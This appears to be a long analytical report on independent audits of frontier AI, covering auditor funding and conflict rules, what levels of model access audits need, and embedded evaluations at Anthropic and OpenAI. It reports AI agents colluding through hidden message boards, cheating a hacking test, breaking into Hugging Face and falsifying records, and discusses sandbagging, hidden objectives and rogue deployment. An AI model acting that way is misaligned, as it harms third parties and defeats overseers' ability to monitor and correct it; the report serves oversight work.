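An auditor with philanthropic funding doesn't have to ask the developer for money, but it still has to ask for access, so the developer keeps much of its power. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for a field that needs to grow. By deciding whom to fund, donors also influence which risks auditors study.

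Koivula and Tlaie propose an industry levy instead. Each leading company would pay a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%, into a common fund. They estimated from mid-2025 spending figures that this would raise about $10–50 million from each company. Brundage and colleagues put the yearly cost of a high-assurance audit at several million dollars, so the fund should cover more than one auditor per company.

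Importantly, the proposed fund, not the company, would both select and pay the auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and auditors would rotate after a set period.

The levy stops an auditor from depending on one company for its fees, but auditors still depend, to a lesser degree, on the industry as a whole. The contributors might all prefer a fund that chooses undemanding auditors. If contributions are voluntary, a company can also stop paying after a bad report. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to provide the first money, so the auditors' independence would depend heavily on the nonprofit's rules about who appoints its board.

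A public body could assign auditors, as Gujarat's regulator does. This would give developers the least opportunity to shop around, and a legal duty to admit the assigned auditor would remove the threat of losing access. Assigning auditors this way would require legislation and officials who can tell a good evaluator from a poor one. Governments also have their own interests, and a ministry that buys AI systems or wants its country's companies to win might be no stricter than the companies.

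An insurer has a more direct reason to want an accurate audit, since it pays if a risky system causes a loss. Koivula and Tlaie cite an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. It became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. They suggest that AI insurers could cut premiums for companies that undergo credible assessments.

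But insurers care about the losses they would have to cover. If nobody can hold a developer liable for some harm, its insurer has little reason to look for that harm. An insurer also gains little from preparing for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it anyway. Koivula and Tlaie recognise that AI's risks are more systemic than those of cars, and they call for strong liability laws to make the scheme work.

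Preventing developers from choosing their own auditors seems more important than finding funding from outside the industry. A developer that must pay a fixed fee to an auditor it did not choose and cannot dismiss has little leverage over the report. The best option would therefore be a public body with the power to assign auditors, and an independent fund could assign them until such a body exists. Ranking selection above funding is partly a guess, because the Gujarat experiment changed both together.

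### The conflict rules in AEF-1

Until somebody else does the choosing, much depends on the evaluators' own rules. The Forum's AEF-1 standard of December 2025 has three that matter most here:

- The company whose system is under test must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest that are relevant to the evaluation, including any equity stake that a competitor of the company holds in the evaluator.
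- The evaluator must answer a checklist question about whether anyone on the evaluation simultaneously works for the company or its direct competitors.

SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks and helped write AEF-1, explains how it applies such rules. It asks companies to cover the costs of some assessments and accepts no funding for others. It discloses in every public report whether the company paid, and it never accepts payment that depends on the results.

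Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. His most persuasive objection is that it asks about ties held "simultaneously", so someone who left a company last month, has just finished consulting for it or is considering a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

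He gives three examples:

- One evaluator on a METR assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR still answered no to the question about simultaneous employment.
- A researcher consulted for OpenAI on persuasion risks, and OpenAI listed him as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.
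- A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his earlier job.

None of this shows that the reports were wrong, and people who leave a company may judge it more harshly than a stranger would. In the first case, Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures, so METR appears to have made the talks public even though the checklist did not cover them. Even with this disclosure, readers could not tell whether an assessor's negotiations with Anthropic had affected the result.

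A cooling-off period would deal with such cases more directly. This is a fixed time during which someone who has left one side may not work on certain matters for the other. It can apply to former employees who become auditors and to auditors who want to join a company they have just assessed.

Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for a frontier company. Koivula and Tlaie note that some of them also hold company shares that they cannot sell for some time after leaving. If people could not audit a former employer for 48 months, few with recent inside experience of a company could audit it. A 48-month period ending in December 2026 would reach back almost to the launch of ChatGPT.

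A reasonable compromise would be to have evaluators disclose ties to the developer going back a long time, but bar them from taking part only if the ties are more recent. Job talks with the developer need a stricter rule, because an evaluator can stop working on the assessment once the talks begin. Evaluators would lose very little expertise by adopting this rule.

Rotating auditors is a weaker remedy. Gujarat already limited an auditor to three consecutive years at a plant, but auditors still needed other plants to hire them, and they still reported false readings on a large scale.

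Bak-Coleman's second objection is that AEF-1 bars the company under test from controlling the auditor but doesn't bar its competitors from doing so. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its embedded assessors would be Goodfire, a startup that studies the internal workings of AI models. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI because of it. It isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

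The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology are stricter about competitors. They let an expert with ties to a rival manufacturer discuss their medical guidelines but not vote on the affected recommendations. The Forum's September 2026 letter is also broader than AEF-1 on this point, because its condition rules out ownership or governance by any frontier company.

He also objects that AEF-1 cannot stop evaluators from worrying about future access, and that it lets their donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. To show how these gaps combine, he imagines an evaluator who has given his shares in an AI company to his sister, is funded by an investor's charity, has a job offer from the company and fears that it will not invite him back. No specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this.

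The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts is the best defence of the standard here. An honest evaluator in that position would have to mention at least the job offer. Bak-Coleman himself quotes a broader test from METR's policy, in which staff write down the full details of any conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". That test could catch a sister's shares or a donor's investments. But the evaluator decides what the outsider would think, and people judge their own conflicts generously, which is why specific questions are useful.

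Fear of losing access is harder to fix with disclosure rules, because every evaluator that depends on an invitation has it. The Forum's letter asks companies not to retaliate, but a company can decline to renew an agreement without giving a reason, so outsiders would struggle to prove retaliation. Contracts that cover several audits in advance would protect evaluators better.

### The dispute over evaluators' funders

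Bak-Coleman's earlier complaint centres on donors' financial stakes in AI companies. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in these companies and fund charities, the charities start evaluation organisations, and staff move freely among all three. He concedes there are exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. He asks how people would react if a charity with money from BP's and Shell's investors had set up the organisations that inspected those companies.

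People involved with the Forum replied by pointing him to AEF-1, which prompted his second post. He expects two further defences: that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and that former employees have sold theirs or changed their minds about the companies. Both would reduce the personal gain from a favourable report. He answers that the structure matters more than any individual's motives, because the public must also be able to trust the evaluators.

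This is a fair point about trust, but it doesn't establish which way the evaluators lean. Donors with shares in AI companies might prefer mild reports, while effective altruists who fear an AI catastrophe might prefer alarming ones. Bak-Coleman also has a position on that danger, since he calls predictions that AI will destroy humanity "crank claims".

The two pressures would not neatly cancel out, because an evaluator could exaggerate the chance that a model escapes human control, judge the company's overall conduct too leniently, and never examine whether the company's products discriminate.

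Replacing every evaluator with ties to effective altruism would exclude many of the existing evaluators, because donors from that movement paid for much of this work when few others would. It would be more practical for each evaluator to publish its main funders and any large stakes those funders hold in AI companies. Readers could then see when several evaluators share the same interests. Funding from a levy or a government would also let new organisations enter the field without relying on the same few charities.

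### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

On 18 September 2026, the day the Forum published its letter, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. It will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations.

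The two companies were already close partners. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on its Claude models. Tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, making this Anthropic's largest deployment. The companies also planned to sell joint products to businesses and governments.

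Nothing in the announcements suggests that Anthropic owns or governs Accenture, or that payment depends on the findings. But the independence condition in the Forum's letter also rules out other significant business with a frontier company, and Accenture fails this part because it earns money by helping customers adopt Claude. A finding that Claude is unsafe for business use could hurt Accenture's own sales.

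Anthropic says it chose Accenture because the firm knows how businesses use AI in practice and will bring that perspective to the evaluations. This is an advantage, since someone who has installed AI agents in banks and hospitals may foresee failures that a research group would miss.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it says the money should come from pooled or government sources, which do not yet exist. Their absence is a reasonable defence of paying an evaluator directly, but it doesn't explain why the evaluator had to be a major commercial partner.

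A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the company's own criteria. Evaluators should have no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has a better case here because it is a large firm with many other clients, so losing Anthropic's business would hurt it less than losing a main client would hurt a small nonprofit. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reported that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI days before its deal with Anthropic. But having tens of thousands of developers who work with Claude Code could amount to operational dependence, and partnerships with both companies give Accenture a stake in the success of the industry as a whole.

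In financial auditing, Koivula and Tlaie recall, Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. US law now restricts what other services auditors may sell to the companies they audit. Accenture could reduce the risk of a similar failure by keeping Faculty's evaluators apart from the staff who sell Claude and by not tying the evaluators' pay or promotion to those sales. Even then, Accenture's leaders would have an interest in both businesses.

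By mid-October, Anthropic had also begun to give a METR team employee-like access, was working with SecureBio and was in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. METR has its own disputed ties to Anthropic, but it does not sell Claude. If METR or another evaluator without a sales partnership repeated a random sample of Accenture's tests, readers would have some evidence of whether Accenture's commercial relationship with Anthropic had affected the results.

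## How much access the auditor needs

Even an independent auditor may learn very little about an AI system if the developer lets it use the system only through a chat window. Developers and auditors have long disagreed about how much more access an audit requires, and researchers have recently begun to measure this.

### What each kind of access can establish

A language model is a neural network that uses layers of arithmetic to turn text into numbers and then into a prediction of the next token (a word or part of one). Auditors can study the model at several depths, and can also ask how the company built and uses it.

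- **Outputs.** Black-box access, to inputs and outputs alone, shows directly how the system behaves in the cases that auditors test. They learn more if the developer switches off the safety filters, shows them the model's written-out reasoning or provides a "helpful-only" version, which has had no training to refuse harmful requests. They can then distinguish a model that won't answer from one that can't.
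- **Output probabilities.** Before a model picks a token, it assigns a probability to every candidate. Auditors who can read these numbers can calculate the chance of a particular harmful reply without waiting for it to appear in tens of thousands of trials. But the same harmful advice can take countless wordings, and each calculation covers only one.
- **Internal activations.** These are the numbers that each layer produces while the model works on a text. Auditors can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in them, such as those that accompany a lie.
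- **Weights and fine-tuning.** Auditors who can compute with the weights can work out which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful reply, instead of guessing. Fine-tuning, which is a little further training, can bring back abilities that the developer tried to remove.
- **Training data and methods.** These help auditors trace a problem to its source. They don't show how the finished model behaves. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, in *Auditing AI*, point out that the same hiring data can produce a discriminatory system or a fair one, depending on how the developer uses it.
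- **Logs and documents.** Logs record what the system did in use, and internal test reports show whether the company's public claims match its own results. Both are only as complete as the company's record-keeping.
- **Staff.** Engineers can explain what a log entry means or why the company dropped a test. They can also save auditors a lot of time, since the right settings for fine-tuning a model may have taken the developer weeks or months to find.

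Researchers draw the line between grey-box (partial) and white-box (full) access in different places. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) counts fine-tuning as a white-box technique. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) counts it as grey-box unless auditors can also redefine what the training optimises. If an audit report describes access only as "grey-box", readers can't tell whether the auditors could fine-tune the model, so the report should list the tools they had.

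Auditors also need time to use their access. In 2025, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones.

### The 2024 argument against black-box audits

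In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated and argued the opposite. When they wrote, outside audits of the leading proprietary models had mainly used black-box access, as far as the public knew.

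"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that auditors need to do more than query a system and see its outputs. A model can receive so many different inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and such guesses have missed jailbreaks (prompts that get past safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). With only this access, auditors cannot examine a filter separately from the model behind it. They also cannot rely on a language model's explanation of its answer, because the explanation often doesn't match its actual reasoning. A developer can also tune its model to any tests it knows about.

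One of their examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Black-box auditors can only collect conversations in which the model did or didn't change its answer to suit a user's politics. With access to the model's activations, they could test whether a classifier can use them to predict if the user is conservative or liberal. If it can't, that is better evidence that the model won't tailor its answers in this way.

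Some successful black-box attacks also depended on deeper access to another model. Researchers designed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using full access to an open model, then tried them on the closed ones.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that auditors need at least black-box access. It gives them concrete evidence about the system they are auditing, and the same methods work regardless of the system's internals. They compare black-box auditing to crash-testing a car without inspecting every component, and think black-box access is more than enough in many cases.

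These positions are compatible, since the minimum access an audit needs may not be enough. Casper and colleagues also conceded that tools for interpreting a model's internals were imperfect and that some black-box attacks on language models were competitive. Their evidence came mostly from studies of individual techniques, so it could not show how much each extra kind of access improves a whole audit.

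### Varying access, data and computing power together

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three kinds of audit to test how much access an auditor needs. They varied how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how much computing capacity it had. The auditor was a probe that received whatever the access level allowed and learned from labelled examples to answer the audit question. Its number of adjustable parameters stood in for computing capacity. The researchers ran each combination 64 times.

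One audit estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|

Here f(x) is the model's yes-or-no prediction, counted as 1 or 0, and A marks the group. If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with a wide range of gaps, each taking five numbers as input. The probe used 4 to 100 queries per estimate and had 500 to 200,000 parameters. Its score was its average error on classifiers it had not trained on.

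More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters, and larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap between two groups' approval rates is a property of the model's outputs, so the main difficulty is having too few outputs. If an auditor subtracts one group's approval rate from the other's, and both rates are near one half, the standard error is about 0.5 with four queries in total and 0.1 with 100.

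Another audit checked for cheating by the developer. For example, when an auditor asks how a lender's model treats one applicant, the lender might return the model's response to someone else. The researchers simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. Each false response came from a similar input that the model classified the other way with about the same confidence. The audit's probe trained on 1 to 1,400 queries per model and had 500 to 100,000 parameters.

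AUROC measures the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen false response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With only yes-or-no predictions, the probe stayed at about 0.50 however many queries or parameters it had. On average, the model's raw confidence score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it retains details of the input, which may differ from the question the auditor asked. Using more than about 100 queries per model brought little improvement.

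The value of access also depended on how skilfully the developer cheated. In a variant where the researchers did not match the confidence of the false response, the raw confidence score was enough to detect the cheating almost perfectly.

The remaining audit tested for lies in four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The transcripts came from an existing dataset in which the models judged simple statements true or false when told either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if a model followed the instruction to deceive and gave the wrong answer for a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. It was trained on 100 to 3,000 transcripts and had about 1,200 to 30,000 parameters.

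With the largest probe, the average AUROC across the four models was:

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and output probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The above and the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The above and five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

One hidden layer provided most of the benefit of access. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 at any access level.

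### When more data can replace access

A level curve joins the combinations of resources that produce equally good audits, just as a contour line on a map joins points at the same height. If P(access, data) is the audit's score with a given amount of each, the level curve for 0.93 joins every combination where P = 0.93. Where the curve slopes, an auditor can make up for less access with more data. Where it runs parallel to the data axis, extra data doesn't improve the audit.

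This table uses the lie-detection results to compare an auditor that has plenty of data but no access to hidden layers with one that has little data but access to the hidden layer nearest the output. The scores are averages over the 64 runs with the largest probe.

| Model | Text and output probabilities, 3,000 transcripts | One hidden layer as well, 100 transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 |
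| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 |

On Gemma, an auditor without access to the hidden layer could do about as well as one with it by collecting 30 times as many transcripts. On Mistral, the extra data more than made up for the missing layer. On Qwen, no amount of data in the experiment came close to making up for it. A rule that set the minimum access based on tests on Gemma would leave an auditor of Qwen with much weaker evidence.

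Qwen's score without hidden layers was still rising slowly at 3,000 transcripts, so more data might narrow the difference. But by then the extra transcripts mostly repeated statements the probe had already seen, and new statements might have helped more.

The high scores also don't carry over well to other kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on others. One of the new tests used models that deliberately chose a wrong answer when a user stated a harmful purpose. On these lies, Llama's probes scored 0.57 with access to output probabilities and 0.49, about chance, with access to every layer. Goyal and colleagues suggest that probes with more access fit their training examples too closely, and may partly have learned to detect the instruction to deceive. An auditor with deep access could then report with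 great confidence that a model wasn't lying when the probe had been trained on a different kind of lie.

The experiment supports choosing the auditor's access to suit the question, but its exact figures are a poor basis for rules. Two of the three audits used tiny classifiers and artificial data. In all three, the auditor could learn from labelled answers, which real auditors seldom have. The probes couldn't be adapted to earlier answers, as a human attacker's questions would be. The researchers didn't test fine-tuning or access to training data, documents or interviews. A better auditing method might also achieve more with the same resources.

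### Searching for hidden objectives

Auditors often don't know what they are looking for. An auditing game tests them under that condition. One group plants a flaw in a model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, the model had an objective of reward hacking, which means earning high marks in training without doing what its developers wanted. It had also been trained to conceal this objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth team, which could only send requests and read replies, did not.

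This evidence is striking but thin, because only one team had the restricted access and the comparison can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the training data.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to admit to these behaviours. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

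With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as raw text, outside the usual chat format. A similar tool forced the target to begin its reply with chosen words and reached 51.6%. Tools that read or altered activations did worse than these two, but on the easiest group of models they still averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat. On the hardest group, no tool improved on chat by more than about two percentage points.

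These results weaken the case that auditors always need white-box access, but they don't overturn the findings of the 2025 game, because the agent never had the training data. The agent also ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and often failed to use the tools it had. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave it the raw-text tool without the helper, it didn't try the tool in two thirds of runs. The best black-box tools also need an interface that a normal chat window lacks, so "black-box" here means more access than the public has.

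Auditors seem to need to fine-tune models that hide their abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes another game, in which a team had to pick out the models that were deliberately underperforming on tests. The team misclassified most of them, even with access to activations and later to training. But training on a single correct demonstration of a task brought out the full ability of every model that had been hiding it. It sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming. Auditors can therefore use fine-tuning to measure what a model can do even when they can't tell whether it was holding back.

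### Why developers limit access

Developers worry first about trade secrets. Output probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and a competitor can train a cheaper imitation on enough of the model's replies. Cen and colleagues think the training procedure reveals the most. Auditors who work for several companies might also pass on what they have learned without meaning to.

Security is a separate concern, because a leak could harm the public as well as the company. A list of weaknesses auditors found in a safety filter would help an attacker. A dishonest auditor could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and wider access might make the weights easier to steal.

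Access can also expose private information. Conversation logs may contain users' medical questions or company secrets, and people whose personal details appear in the training data never agreed to let an auditor see them. Finally, company staff have to set up the accounts, supervise the visit and answer questions, often just before a release.

These risks depend heavily on how a developer provides access. Theft of the weights would probably do the most lasting damage, because a company cannot recall a stolen copy. But in Casper and colleagues' comparison of auditing techniques, the only thing unrestricted access adds to well-controlled white-box access is the ability to copy the weights. Auditors can attack, interpret and fine-tune a model that never leaves the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues also argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to carry know-how to a rival,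 since developers regularly try to recruit one another's researchers.

### Ways to give access more safely

A controlled interface lets auditors run their own analyses on the developer's servers without downloading the model. Such an interface is hard to design because some combinations of the model's internal numbers would let a user reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

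Auditors can also develop their tests on a mock model and mock data that they can fully access. The developer then runs the finished tests on the real system. This protects secrets well, but an auditor who finds something odd has to write another test and wait for the developer to run it. The mock model may also not share the real one's peculiarities.

A secure room at the company suits more open-ended work. Auditors use the company's machines there and take nothing away. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, and had more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries when Casper and colleagues wrote. Companies can also set accounts to expire automatically, record every file opened, and have auditors sign confidentiality agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to host outside evaluators in a similar way.

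For sensitive data, the company can let auditors run supervised queries instead of handing over files. An auditor might ask how many training examples rewarded a certain behaviour and receive a total, plus a sample with names removed. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise what is too sensitive to share. Auditors would need to check these summaries against some of the originals, because the company might control the AI system that writes them.

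Cen and colleagues raise the possibility of capping queries, since someone who made enough of them could in theory reconstruct any model. But a cap can easily defeat the purpose of the audit. If a developer claims a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 but allows only 1,000 queries, the auditor cannot verify the claim from outputs alone.

Cryptographic methods could one day let auditors verify facts about a model or dataset without seeing either, but they are still too inefficient for routine use on large models. Charnock and colleagues conclude that existing safeguards can probably contain the risks of deeper access. This seems right for supervised work on site but is less certain for remote interfaces, which designers have yet to make both flexible and secure.

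### Matching access to the question

The EU's code asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. Black-box access with minimal information might suit a minor update, grey-box access with substantial information might suit a significant jump in ability, and white-box access with comprehensive information might suit a step change.

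This is a sensible way to decide how much effort to spend on auditing a model, but the access an auditor needs also depends on the question. An auditor can estimate a fairness gap in the most powerful model from its outputs, but needs training records to find out whether training rewarded deception, even in a minor update.

The table gives rough minimums, based on the evidence so far, for the access an auditor needs to support a favourable answer. A single bad output may be enough to refute one.

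| Audit question | Minimum access | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the product refuse typical harmful requests? | Outputs of the version customers use, with filters on | A skilled attacker finds a prompt that the auditors missed |
| Does the model treat two groups differently on average? | Outputs, with enough queries for each group | The queries don't resemble real use |
| What could the model do without its safeguards? | Outputs of a helpful-only version with filters off, plus fine-tuning | Someone with better methods draws out more |
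| Is a low test score hiding greater ability? | Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations | The training also teaches the model something new |
| Did the developer return the model's real responses? | Activations, including the layer nearest the input | The developer fakes the activations too |
| Is the model lying? | Output probabilities and many labelled examples for some models; at least one hidden layer for others | The lies differ from the labelled examples |
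| Does the model have a hidden objective? | Outputs with raw-text and forced-opening tools; preferably weights and training data too | The model conceals the objective well |
| Did training reward bad behaviour? | Training data and methods, with staff to explain them | The records are incomplete |
| Did the company follow its release procedure? | Dated documents, logs and private interviews with staff | The company withholds a document |
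| Would the company notice its own AI agents misbehaving? | Monitoring logs and permission to plant test cases | Agents also run where nobody monitors them |

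## Working inside the company

At the start of 2026, outside evaluators mostly worked from models and documents that AI companies chose to share. By the end of the year, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let several evaluators work inside their companies. The terms varied widely, and some of the evaluators said publicly that theirs were inadequate.

### METR's risk reviews

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using for their own work between 16 February and 16 March. The companies let METR use their most capable internal models and gave it information they don't normally publish, such as how they use those models themselves.

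METR investigated whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing. It studied what the agents could do, how well aligned they were and how the companies monitored them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.

This judgement covered what agents could have done during one four-week period. METR published it in May, two months after the period ended, and the companies could have changed both the agents and the monitoring by then.

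METR has also reviewed risk reports that Anthropic wrote about itself. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both a redacted and an unredacted draft, so METR knew what ordinary readers would not see.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of a catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automated research and development. METR published its original review and a version that allows for changes it expected Anthropic to make to its public report. Each has an appendix on how the two differ. METR promised a further update if Anthropic's final changes affected METR's opinions.

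A reviewer can find a bad inference in a company's argument without visiting the company, but facts that the company left out or never knew are much harder to find.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some found a way to leave one another messages. They worked together on ways to cheat the test, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for clues about how the scoring worked. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

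OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to investigate. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist did the work. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions they agreed with OpenAI on 29 July:

1. Which models took part in the attack, and did OpenAI use them internally or intend to release them?
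2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they did?
6. Did separate copies of the models collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI added the question about the test. The others resemble questions that METR had already proposed for investigating incidents like this.

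The researchers took no payment. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board. They also used roughly $400,000 worth of computing on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free.

The return visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the team had only about 285 transcripts, records of an agent's reasoning and actions. On the second visit, OpenAI explained that it had selected these by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a sample can show how the attack worked, but it would exaggerate the share of agents that took part. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone. Some were also in the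 first set, and the team reviewed about 1,300 in all.

#### What the team found

About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Once it began, more than 90% of the agents active on the board quickly took part. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the group cheat.

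At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed clear interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified actions or results. All the falsifications the team found were small, obvious tests. The agents said they wanted to fool the automated scoring, and the team saw no case of an agent saying it wanted to deceive people.

The test contributed to the cheating. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the permitted way, and agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat.

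The team also checked whether OpenAI's records were complete. It picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, so the team thought they contained a little over 90% of that activity. Auditors could check other company logs the same way, by taking events from one record and looking for them in another.

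#### What it could not settle

The agreed scope left out some of the most important questions. The team did not investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. It also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or OpenAI's plans to prevent another one. To judge how likely a similar incident is, one would need answers to most of these questions.

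OpenAI also limited the period covered to 26 June–13 July, and nearly all the data came from the final week of that period. But OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July.

The researchers could not query the main model involved, an internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. Without access, the researchers could not run simple experiments, such as giving the model only solvable tasks to see whether it still cheated. OpenAI also redacted some context about how it had trained and used the model, to protect its intellectual property.

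There was also too much text for the team to read. A million tokens takes about 50 hours to read at an ordinary speed. One person would have needed more than 30 working years to read all the transcripts if each had been a million tokens long, and many were several times longer. The team therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used for the other 5% of the attackers. These agents made errors that the team missed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them.

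A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called this unacceptable and argued that the method would fail completely if the models were scheming together. Another replied that OpenAI had at least let the team return when its initial access was insufficient. The criticism is fair, although the team had no practical way to read everything itself. An unrelated open model running on OpenAI's servers could have repeated some of the analysis without the transcripts going to a competitor.

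OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. The researchers reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Such comments can fix mistakes, but they also give the company some influence over how alarming a report sounds.

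OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. The outside team had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims. In it, OpenAI says that the outside assessment informed its analysis and that it had engaged the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings. For events outside the agreed dates, the public therefore had to rely mainly on OpenAI and advisers it had chosen.

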